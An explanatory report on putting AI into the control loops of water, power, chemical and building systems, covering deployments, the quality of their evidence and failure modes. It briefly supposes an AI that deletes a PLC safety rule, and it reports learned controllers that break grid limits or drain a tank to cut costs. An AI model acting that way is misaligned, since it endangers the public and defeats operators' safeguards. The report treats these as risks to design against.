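# AI in the Control Loops of Critical Infrastructure: Benefits, Failure Modes and How to Decide

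## What is a control loop, and where can AI sit in one?

A control system measures a physical quantity, compares it with a target and acts on equipment to reduce the difference. Such systems run power grids, waterworks, refineries, railways and the heating of large buildings. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or directly control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). Much OT serves critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and fuel supply whose failure would harm a whole region or country. Most OT follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Operators and vendors are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data. Whether they should depends a good deal on where the AI sits in the system and what it is allowed to do.

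A water tank is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that a town's storage tank is 4 metres deep and the operator wants 3 metres of water in it. That target is the setpoint. A sensor near the floor of the tank measures the level and sends the reading, 2.8 metres, to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs fixed control logic for a machine or process. The PLC subtracts the reading from the setpoint, gets an error of 0.2 metres, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. A very simple rule would be

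$$\text{valve opening} = 40\% + 50\% \times (\text{setpoint} - \text{level in metres}),$$

which gives 50%. The valve, which is the actuator here, moves to that position, more water flows in, the level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the PLC runs the same calculation again. This repeating cycle is the control loop. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, the US standards institute, in its 2023 guide to OT security.

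The simple rule has a weakness. If the town happens to draw exactly as much water as a half-open valve lets in, the level stays at 2.8 metres for good. The standard remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command to the valve, $e$ is the error, and the three constants $K$ are gains that an engineer tunes. The integral term grows as long as the error persists, so it pushes the valve past 50% until the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. PLCs include PID as a standard function.

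### Supervision, safety systems and what makes OT different

A water company has many tanks and pumps, often miles apart. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems connect them. A control centre polls each site for data at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and can send back new setpoints. Where the equipment is on one site, as in a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) does the equivalent job, with a supervisory controller sending setpoints to local controllers. Operators watch levels and alarms and can change setpoints on screens known as human-machine interfaces.

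Loops can also be nested. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022; PI is PID without the derivative term) describes a tank with two controllers. One compares the level with its target and outputs a desired flow rate, which becomes the setpoint for the other. So ordinary automation already changes setpoints routinely.

The safety system is separate from all this. In the town's tank it might be a float switch at 3.8 metres, wired to its own shut-off valve, which closes regardless of what the PLC commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use a more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and is used only to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from ordinary control so that a fault in one would not disable the other. Some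 modern products let the two communicate, and NIST counts the exchange of information as an advantage. Anyone adding AI to a plant therefore has to check which design it has, because the separation limits the damage from a bad command.

OT differs from office IT in ways that matter for AI. A failure in an office system mostly delays business, whereas a failure in OT can injure people, release chemicals or wreck equipment. A late response may be as bad as a wrong one. NIST puts the life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Operators may be unable to reboot a system while the process runs, and they often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator need to test a software update before it is installed, so known flaws can go unfixed for a long time. An AI supplier that replaces its model every few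 months is hard to fit into this schedule, because each new version also has to be tested. NIST began revising its OT guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), partly because the threats to OT have changed.

### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where a device sits. A team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published this six-level hierarchy in 1992. Its levels run from the equipment that touches the process up to head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, maps AI uses to these levels. The table below adapts the guidance's examples to the water company.

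| Level | What sits there | In the water company | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, inlet valve | Readings that serve as training data for a model elsewhere |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | A small pre-trained model on the PLC that flags abnormal readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screens, SCADA | A model that spots early signs of a failing pump and alerts the operator |
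| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | A model that predicts when each pump will need maintenance |
| 4 | Business network of the site | Office computers at the works | A language model that helps to plan repair jobs |
| 5 | Enterprise network | Head-office servers | A model that compares plant and office data for signs of intrusion |

CISA groups levels 4 and 5 together, so the division between the last two rows is approximate. AI does not usually run at level 0, where the devices only supply it with data.

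*The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the cybersecurity training institute SANS, explains that the model was meant to describe good practice for separating plant networks from business networks, not to be a security scheme, and that security staff adopted it because it shows where protections can go. Devices at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer defences. NIST's guide therefore recommends that firewalls allow traffic only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer at level 4 cannot communicate directly with a PLC.

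People in the industry disagree about whether the hierarchy still fits. At a 2019 industry conference, Brad Hegrat argued that the convergence of plant and office networks had made it obsolete. Joel Langill granted that the network architecture was "probably dead" but defended the layering as a way of seeing how the pieces should work together. A text published by the International Society of Automation (ISA) still calls the hierarchy essential to control system design. AI adds a complication because it can run at one level and act on another. For example, a model on a head-office server that writes setpoints to the tank runs at level 5 but acts at level 2 or below. The level it acts on matters more for judging risk.

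### Buildings are OT too

NIST's definition of OT also covers building automation, including heating and ventilation, lighting, electrical supply, fire systems and door access. Lifts work in a similar way. A temperature sensor sends readings to a building controller, which adjusts the airflow from a ventilation unit. This is the same loop as in the tank example, with air in place of water. At a door, a badge reader sends a credential to a controller, an access server checks it, and the lock opens or stays shut. The server may be on the premises or in the cloud.

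The consequences of poor control vary widely within one building. Poor control makes an office stuffy, while a door that stays locked during a fire can kill. Cooling failures in a hospital or a control room fall somewhere in between. Owners have also added automation to many older buildings. NIST now runs a separate project on the cybersecurity of building systems.

### From fixed rules to language models

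Conventional automation takes several forms, none of which requires learning. Fixed logic pairs conditions with actions, such as closing the inlet valve if the level passes 3.5 metres. PID computes a command from the error, as above. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model to simulate the process over the next minutes or hours and searches for the series of moves that costs least while staying within limits. It carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. It could fill the tank early, while electricity is cheap, without letting the level go above 3.5 metres.

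Predictive machine learning fits a function to past data and applies it to new inputs. For example, a model trained on past demand, weather and time of day might predict the town's demand at seven tomorrow morning. Its output is a number or a label, which has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. In process plants the most common form is the soft sensor, a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as product quality, from things that are easy to measure. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judged that soft sensing is more widely adopted in industry than any other use of machine learning. The same survey describes hybrid models, in which a data-driven part corrects or feeds a model built from physics. A plant can therefore run model predictive control with a learned component, and an operator may not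 think of that as AI.

Reinforcement learning produces something closer to a controller. The algorithm tries actions, receives a score for each result, and adjusts a policy (a function from measurements to actions) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) describes a test at Uppsala University on two real water tanks, one above the other. Every two seconds, a neural network used the sensor signals and the target to help set the pump's voltage. The score was minus the distance between the lower tank's level and its target. During training, the algorithm randomly varied the voltage to find out how other settings would perform.

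PID could have handled these tanks, as the three researchers acknowledge. They chose an easy task to show that standard reinforcement learning could be slow on it or even fail outright, and that a crude proportional controller, much like the simple valve rule above, helped a great deal when they added it as a guide:

$$u = K\,(y^{\text{ref}} - y) + g_\theta(x, y^{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is ordinary feedback on the gap between the target $y^{\text{ref}}$ and the level $y$. The second is the network's correction, where $x$ is the state of the tanks and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. An engineer can read off what the first term will do at any level, but the second has no such rule to read. Controllers like this, whose behaviour comes from training on data, are called learned controllers.

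An AI agent today usually means software built on a large language model that plans and takes actions through tools with little step-by-step instruction. The model receives text, which may include instructions, sensor readings and pages of a manual, and predicts the text that follows, one fragment at a time. Some of its output is requests to tools, such as writing a setpoint of 2.6 metres for a tank. Other software carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Suppliers usually build in some randomness, as CISA notes, so the same input may not give the same output twice, whereas a PID block with the same settings and the same history of readings always gives the same command.

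### Four levels of authority

How much an AI system may do is called its level of authority, and it depends little on the kind of AI. A language model can be limited to writing suggestions, while a very small predictive model can control a valve directly. There are four levels, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to compare how the same forecast, of heavy demand at seven in the morning, would affect the tank at each one.

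- **Advise.** The AI puts a message on the operator's screen: raise the level to 3.4 metres before seven. The operator does so or doesn't.
- **Change setpoints.** The AI writes 3.4 into the control system itself. The PLC still works the valve, and it can reject any setpoint above 3.5.
- **Move actuators.** The AI sends valve positions directly, and the PID calculation drops out. Now the AI has to answer on time in every cycle. If it stalls with the valve open, the tank goes on filling until something else intervenes.
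- **Rewrite control logic.** The AI edits the program in the PLC. It might delete the rule that closes the valve at 3.5 metres because that rule keeps interrupting the morning fill.

An operator can reverse a setpoint change by typing in the old value. Altered logic is harder to notice, and it stays in the PLC after someone disconnects the AI. NIST advises operators to leave the key switch on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming, so an AI with standing permission to rewrite logic would need an exception to that advice. The float switch at 3.8 metres still works in all four cases, provided the AI cannot reach it.

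Real designs do not always fit into one level. In the earlier work on tuning PI controllers, a trained agent adjusts the controllers' gains on a simulated tank. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) also combines reinforcement learning with PID, and its tests include a simulated two-tank process. The formula stays fixed while its constants change. This is milder than rewriting logic but closest to that level, because a wrong gain changes how the loop responds to every later disturbance.

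"AI in the loop" can refer to any of these arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The same water company could reasonably use a model to forecast demand, let a model change setpoints within a narrow band, and bar all models from changing the PLC's program.

### Learned and networked are separate properties

People discussing AI and infrastructure tend to merge two worries, that a controller learned its behaviour and that it is connected to the outside world. A controller can have either property without the other. A PLC can run a small pre-trained model with no link beyond the plant, and a heating controller with fixed rules can be on the internet so that a contractor can adjust it from home. A cloud service that learns from a building's data and sends back setpoints has both properties, and an isolated PID loop has neither.

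These problems need different remedies. Unplugging the network cable won't fix a model that responds badly to an unusual storm, and a remote login with a default password remains a risk however thoroughly the model is tested. In practice, AI and network connections often arrive together, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. How much connection an AI needs depends partly on its authority. If it runs outside the plant and only advises, data can leave through a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets traffic pass one way, and the operator can read the advice on a separate office computer. If it also changes setpoints, it needs a path back in, which an intruder may be able to use too.

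## What has AI achieved where it already runs equipment?

The best-documented learned controllers run cooling plants and, at a Japanese chemical works, a distillation column. The companies involved report savings of 9% to 40%. Those figures are hard to compare because the AI had different authority at each site and each company used a different baseline.

### Google's data centres

Data centres use pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) to remove the heat their servers produce. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested a system that advised operators on how to run this equipment. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe how engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. These networks predicted the site's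 power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant outside its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy, which amounted to a 15% cut in overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. In a hypothetical building where the computers use 100 units of electricity and everything else uses 20, that 15% cut would save 3 units out of 120, or 2.5% of the total.

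Engineers tested the AI sensibly, by switching its recommendations on and off at a live data centre. But Evans and Gao show only one day of results, on which the PUE fell and then jumped back, and do not say how many other test days there were. They also describe the saving as "up to" 40% in one paragraph and as consistently 40% in another.

The operators prompted the move to direct control. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance that it is better to spread the cooling load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the site could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system Google built in response, which by then was running in several data centres.

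Every five minutes, a cloud service takes a snapshot of the data centre's sensor readings. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software discards any action that would break a safety constraint written by the operators, or whose effect it cannot predict with confidence. It sends the best remaining actions to the data centre's local control system, which checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao do not list the actions the AI can choose from. Because the local system stands between the AI and the machinery, this arrangement is closest to giving the AI authority to change setpoints.

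They count eight safeguards, including those two checks. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant. The conventional rules stay in place as a backup. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and their commands override the AI's. Google also deliberately limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. It planned to widen that range as the technology matured.

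Gamble and Gao report that the power needed per ton of cooling (a ton is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts) improved on the sites' own past performance by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. This is a weaker test than switching the system on and off, because the measured improvement includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as the weather or the condition of the machines. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the baseline years include the period when operators were already following the AI's advice. They attribute the growth in savings to more training data, which is plausible, but their post does not separate that effect from other causes.

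Even the type of AI Google used is uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it may have been a predictive model combined with a search. The distinction matters little for safety, because the system is a learned controller either way.

### Two cooling plants, tested on alternate days

Google and DeepMind later worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, to adapt the method for other people's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which is the best-designed of the deployments described here. One site was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

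Both plants chill water, pump it to the buildings and send the extracted heat to cooling towers. Running the towers harder increases their power use but reduces that of the chillers, and the best balance changes with the weather and the load. Trane's ordinary controller manages this balance with fixed rules that switch machines on and off and choose their setpoints. The AI took over that job, choosing values every five minutes for up to 12 settings, such as the chilled water temperature and the number of pumps running, while the existing local controllers continued to track the setpoints.

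The method worked by elimination. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every fixed limit. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds. A combination survived only if, for each of those quantities,

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and that for one combination the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a spread of 0.6. The sum is 45.2, so the software discards it, although the average alone would have passed. From the survivors it normally took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cycles it instead tried something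 promising but uncertain, in order to learn. A day has 288 five-minute cycles, so that is about 14 experiments a day on a working building.

The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. Luo and colleagues explain that the software can guarantee it never requests a forbidden setting, but it can keep conditions within bounds only if its predictions are right. In practice, it broke the 24 limits on conditions about as often as Trane's rules did.

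Trane's rules controlled the equipment by default. The AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand, but only Trane could switch it back on.

The AI and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The plant used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, so the saving over a typical neglected plant would probably have been larger.

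One reason for caution is that Luo and colleagues all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near capacity and leave little to optimise. The trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, so a site with a long hot summer might save less over a year. Savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The cause of Google's rise from 12% to 30% is uncertain for the same reason.

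Much of the paper describes the difficulties of the work. The plants had less than a year of records, in which the rule-based controller had nearly always done the same thing in the same conditions. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from weather and load and ignored the controller's settings, so they were useless for choosing settings even though their predictions looked accurate. The team caught this by checking the networks against a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers already knew, such as that running two chillers at low load wastes energy. It eventually trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much. The team wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers to run, instead of using learning, because a chiller should not start and stop more than once every two hours and the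 networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Writing down the constraints was another problem. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to specify every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, which left the software with no permitted action, and others ruled out things that Trane's own controller did routinely. In Rawat's independent reading, the trial amounts to two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

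### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the plant saves steam by using as much waste heat as possible. PID and advanced process control (methods such as model predictive control) had not achieved both. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press report sponsored by Yokogawa, the Japanese supplier of the AI.

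The two companies began the project in 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from plant data and trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on it, so the AI made its early mistakes in simulation. Engineers reviewed its decisions and had it retrained when they could not explain them. For the next six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators who accepted them entered them into the control system themselves. Then the companies let it set the valves directly. The AI has more authority here than in either cooling project, because it moves actuators.

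The plant kept its rule-based limits on what the AI could do and left its alarms and safety instrumentation active. The AI is meant to keep the level within 5% of the target. Operators can stop it at any time and return to the conventional system. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, so the fallback depends on staff who remember how to do that.

The AI ran the column for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator had to take over, and the column produced nothing below specification. This is a good result, but 840 hours is too short to show much about rare failures. The trial continued after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. When Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption in March 2023, the AI had controlled the column for almost a year, in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reported a 40% cut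 in steam use, relative to the steam the plant had used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The figure therefore covers one task on one column, and the comparison is with an operator who controlled two valves alongside other work.

At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that the AI had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* interviews the plant's staff, one of whom puts the model's reliability at 100%. According to the same interviews, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

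The two Yokogawa pages also appear to conflict. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the maintenance shutdown, but the later page describes a new version, with better stability, starting in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have worked but the companies replaced it anyway. Anyone relying on the claim that the model withstands changes to the plant should ask which version ran when.

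Yokogawa has since used the algorithm on a larger process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several AI agents (its term for separate learned controllers, not language models) now control the process. Early results show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less use of power. Aramco and Yokogawa had not finished their detailed evaluation when they published these numbers.

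### What the deployments have in common

| Deployment | What the AI could do | Compared with | Period | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advise | The same site with the advice switched off | Not stated | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | Probably change setpoints | The sites' past performance | About nine months | 12%, later about 30%, per ton of cooling |
| Trane sites | Change setpoints, switch machines on and off | Tuned rules, on alternate days | Three months per site | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
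| ENEOS | Move two valves | Earlier manual control | Almost a year | 40% of steam for one task |

The lowest savings in the table come from the most careful comparison. Four results from different plants can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if weak baselines inflate the other figures.

All these processes are slow. Water temperatures and the level in a column drift over minutes, and the AI at the Trane sites had a minute to make each decision. If it failed to respond, little would happen before the old controller took over. That would not be true of equipment that has to react to a short circuit on a power line. Each AI also had one limited task in a plant that conventional automation continued to run. Rawat finds that companies using reinforcement learning commercially, in areas such as online advertising and taxi dispatch, also confine the learned part to one component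 of a system they already trust.

Energy use was also a convenient goal because meters record it and a poor decision wastes only a little electricity. None of these projects was designed to test whether AI can keep a system reliable. Operators also rarely publicize trials they abandon, so the published cases probably look better than the typical one.

This gap in the evidence matters most for power grids and water. It isn't clear that anyone has published an independent evaluation of a learned controller running a live grid or waterworks in 2025 or 2026. Utilities publish little about their control rooms, so a learned controller may be running unreported. Recent research papers on both use simulations. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to keep voltage steady in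 local grids and tests them on a simulated version of a university campus network. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a town's water network in which the algorithm decides when to run the pumps. One baseline for that problem follows rules based on the tank level, much like an ordinary waterworks, but the others include choosing at random and running the same pump all the time. Among the cases above, the Fadhili gas plant, which is part of a fuel supply, is the closest to a real deployment in critical infrastructure, and its numbers are preliminary.

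### How far to trust the figures

In every case so far, the people who measured the saving had built or bought the system, though their numbers may still be accurate. ENEOS has kept the AI running for four years on a column whose product it has to sell, which is better evidence that the AI is useful than the 40% figure is. However, the project won a company award and a lot of publicity, which weakens this evidence because they would make the project awkward to drop.

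Honest researchers can overstate savings too. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, looked at 80 papers that tested advanced control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in real commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from the rooms next door. If a controller lets one room cool down, its neighbours lose heat to it and their own heating has to work harder. When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error is

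$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ is how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. A room with no outside wall has $\alpha_{10} = 0$, and its apparent saving is entirely fictitious.

In a simulation of a building in Indiana over five cold days, advanced control ran in one quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved 62 cents out of $40.66, or 1.5%.

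Reported energy savings depend on which equipment was metered. Luo and colleagues measured the whole chiller plant, so they avoided this error. But their AI sometimes supplied water as warm as its limit allowed, and if that made the fans inside the buildings run harder, their measurement would have missed the extra electricity. At Yokkaichi, the question is whether another unit could have used the waste heat that the column now takes.

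Short tests also weaken the evidence. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi and Pergantis, 2025) recommends testing for at least seven days, and ideally a month or more. The Trane trials and the ENEOS run easily meet that standard. Khabbazi and Pergantis counted roughly 2,900 papers on the two methods in buildings, of which 90 field-tested predictive control and 16 field-tested reinforcement learning.

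### What a better conventional controller might have saved

Someone deciding whether to install a learned controller needs to know how much it improves on good ordinary control, but most published figures compare it with mediocre control. *Energy performance evaluation ASHRAE Guideline 36 control and reinforcement learning* describes tests in a commercial building test facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The facility ran once with conventional control, once with standard rules published by the engineering society ASHRAE, and once with reinforcement learning. Compared with conventional control, the standard rules cut HVAC energy by 45% and reinforcement learning cut it by 66%. The fixed rules therefore achieved about two-thirds of the AI's saving, though the AI still used 38% less energy than they did.

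A comparison in an occupied house in Indiana found a much smaller gap. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month on the same heat pump. Compared with a constant setpoint, predictive control cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% and reinforcement learning cut it by 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 30.9% and 2.6% to 38.3%, overlap almost completely. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler and drew three complaints from the occupants. It had a clearer advantage in labour, as the researchers estimate that setting it up in another house would take about six days, against nine for predictive control. Both methods used a model fitted to data, but the engineers fixed the predictive controller's model before deployment, while the reinforcement learning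 kept adapting.

ENEOS can fairly reply that its engineers had tried PID and advanced process control on the column and neither worked. Sakura said they chose the column for that reason and left alone the loops where conventional control already worked. Nobody outside the company has checked how hard the engineers tried, but this is a sound way to choose where to use AI.

The answer is less favourable to the AI for the cooling plants. Google's operators learned from the AI's advice to spread the load over more machines, and an engineer could program that into a conventional controller as a rule. At the Trane sites, one of the AI's gains came from running the cooling towers harder in some conditions, where the old rules kept the water leaving the towers at a fixed temperature setpoint. A rule that lowered the setpoint in those conditions would capture part of the gain. An owner could therefore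 use AI to study a plant's records and program the best of what it finds into the existing controller, without putting the AI in the control loop. The owner would lose any savings that depend on new decisions every five minutes, and neither Google nor Trane measured how large those savings were.

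## How do learned controllers go wrong when nobody attacks them?

Most failures of learned controllers begin when the plant no longer matches the training data, which records how the plant behaved during one period, with particular equipment, sensors and weather.

### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a learned controller, trained on two years of records, directly sets the position of the inlet valve on the town's water tank. Over the next year, scale builds up in the inlet pipe, so a half-open valve lets in less water than before. The model still predicts the old flow, so the controller opens the valve too little and the tank is low when morning demand arrives. Engineers call this gradual loss of accuracy drift. A PID loop copes with it quite well because its integral term corrects any lasting error, whatever the cause. A learned controller can do the same only if its designers built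 in that ability or training happened to produce it.

Luo and colleagues encountered several kinds of drift at the two Trane sites. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt, mineral scale and corrosion foul their heat exchangers, and cleaning restores the capacity immediately. Temperature sensors drift out of calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Even good maintenance can therefore make a model less accurate if it had adjusted to a dirty chiller or a miscalibrated sensor. The AI learned to correct for some miscalibration, and the team retrained it daily, but each day added only about 300 new examples.

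Drift can show up within weeks. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a building controller whose model was built from data recorded before 15 January 2025, when real occupants were giving off heat. On 11 February, the controller kept cooling although the air was below the upper temperature limit. The researchers traced this to the older data, and after an update the temperature followed the limit closely. The controller still beat the ordinary one overall, so the drift only reduced the saving.

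Conditions missing from the training data, such as a record heatwave or a burst main, can arrive within an hour. A network will still produce an output, and it will look no different from a well-founded one. The consequences vary widely between experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a controller in simulation on buildings with worse insulation than the one it had trained on. Temperatures typically strayed about 0.1°C outside the comfort range, and about 0.5°C at worst, but energy use rose in every case, so an owner who looked only at comfort would not notice the problem.

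Some results favour the learned controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tested several on a simulated process-control task. After a sudden disturbance, the best-balanced one brought the process back to within 2% of its target in 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a conventional controller. Another learned controller in the same test reacted more strongly to sensor noise. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified model of a building and then ran in the real building for a two-month cooling season. It held the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. But Khabbazi and Pergantis's count of field tests showed that such transfers are rare.

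### An objective that leaves something out

A learned controller optimizes the score its designers wrote down. If the score for a water tank is the electricity bill, the controller may learn to keep the tank nearly empty, because pumping water to a lower level takes less energy. The bill falls, and the shortage of stored water goes unnoticed until firefighters need it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect on a simulated transmission grid in *PowerZooJax*. They trained a controller to decide every half hour which of 54 generators to run and how hard, using British demand data on a standard 118-node test network. One version was rewarded only for low operating cost. The second had the same reward, plus penalties for overloading lines or keeping too little generation in reserve, which grew during training. They tested both versions under normal conditions and under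 two kinds of stress.

| Controller | Cost per day | Overload rate, normal | Overload rate, line limits cut to 85% | Overload rate, demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for low cost only | £1.58m | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Also penalised for violations | £3.50m | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The cheap version saved money by breaking limits that were not part of its reward. The penalties removed all of the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, but they more than doubled the cost. Even a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost less than the version with penalties, at £2.89m. That version's overload rate also nearly tripled when the lines had less capacity than normal. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their simulator do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid. In *RL2Grid* (2025), another set of simulated grid problems, controllers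 trained to respect operating limits performed poorly and still missed the safety thresholds.

A missing term in the objective is harder to add when nobody knows what it is. In the Indiana house, the reinforcement learning controller learned both its objective and its model by imitating the heat pump's existing control. Mulayim and colleagues found that the weight it gave to temperature started near zero, so it let the house get quite cold on the first day. An occupant complained on the second day, when the weight was already rising. Occupants complained twice more when the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour. Their stated preference had left out something about comfort that no controller could have inferred from the setpoint alone. Some of the savings also came from keeping the house cooler. After the researchers corrected for indoor temperature, the learned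 controller's saving fell from 20.9% to 8.0%, and the predictive controller's fell from 18.1% to 11.3%.

### Why the cheapest-looking action often isn't

Many learned controllers, including the Trane system, predict the cost of a large number of possible actions and choose the one with the lowest predicted cost. This tends to select actions whose cost the model underestimates, even when the model is accurate on average.

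Suppose a controller can choose among 100 settings that all truly cost £1,000 a day, and that its predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2%, or £20. Any one prediction has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations too low. Over 100 settings, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 90\%.$$

On average, the lowest of 100 such predictions is about 2.5 standard deviations below the truth. The expected error on the chosen setting is therefore

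$$2.5 \times 2\% = 5\%.$$

The controller predicts a cost of £950 and the plant pays £1,000.

Settings do differ in true cost, so some of the predicted saving is usually real. If true costs varied with a standard deviation of 1% and the prediction errors stayed at 2%, the chosen setting would look about 5.6% cheaper than average but would actually be about 1.1% cheaper. Searching more settings increases the exaggeration. With 100,000 independent predictions, the number of combinations the Trane software could generate, the lowest would be about 4.4 standard deviations below the average. In practice, similar settings have similar errors, so the effective number of independent predictions is smaller.

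The problem gets worse far from the training data, where the network's errors are larger because training has not corrected its predictions. Suppose the plant has often used 50 of the 100 settings, for which the errors are 2%, and has never tried the other 50, for which they are 6%. The familiar setting with the lowest predicted cost will appear about 4.5% cheaper than it is, and the equivalent unfamiliar one about 13.5% cheaper. The controller will almost always pick an unfamiliar setting, although all 100 cost the same. The plant then runs in conditions where the engineers have the least evidence about pressure, temperature or wear. If the model is also wrong about those, the chosen setting may break a limit.

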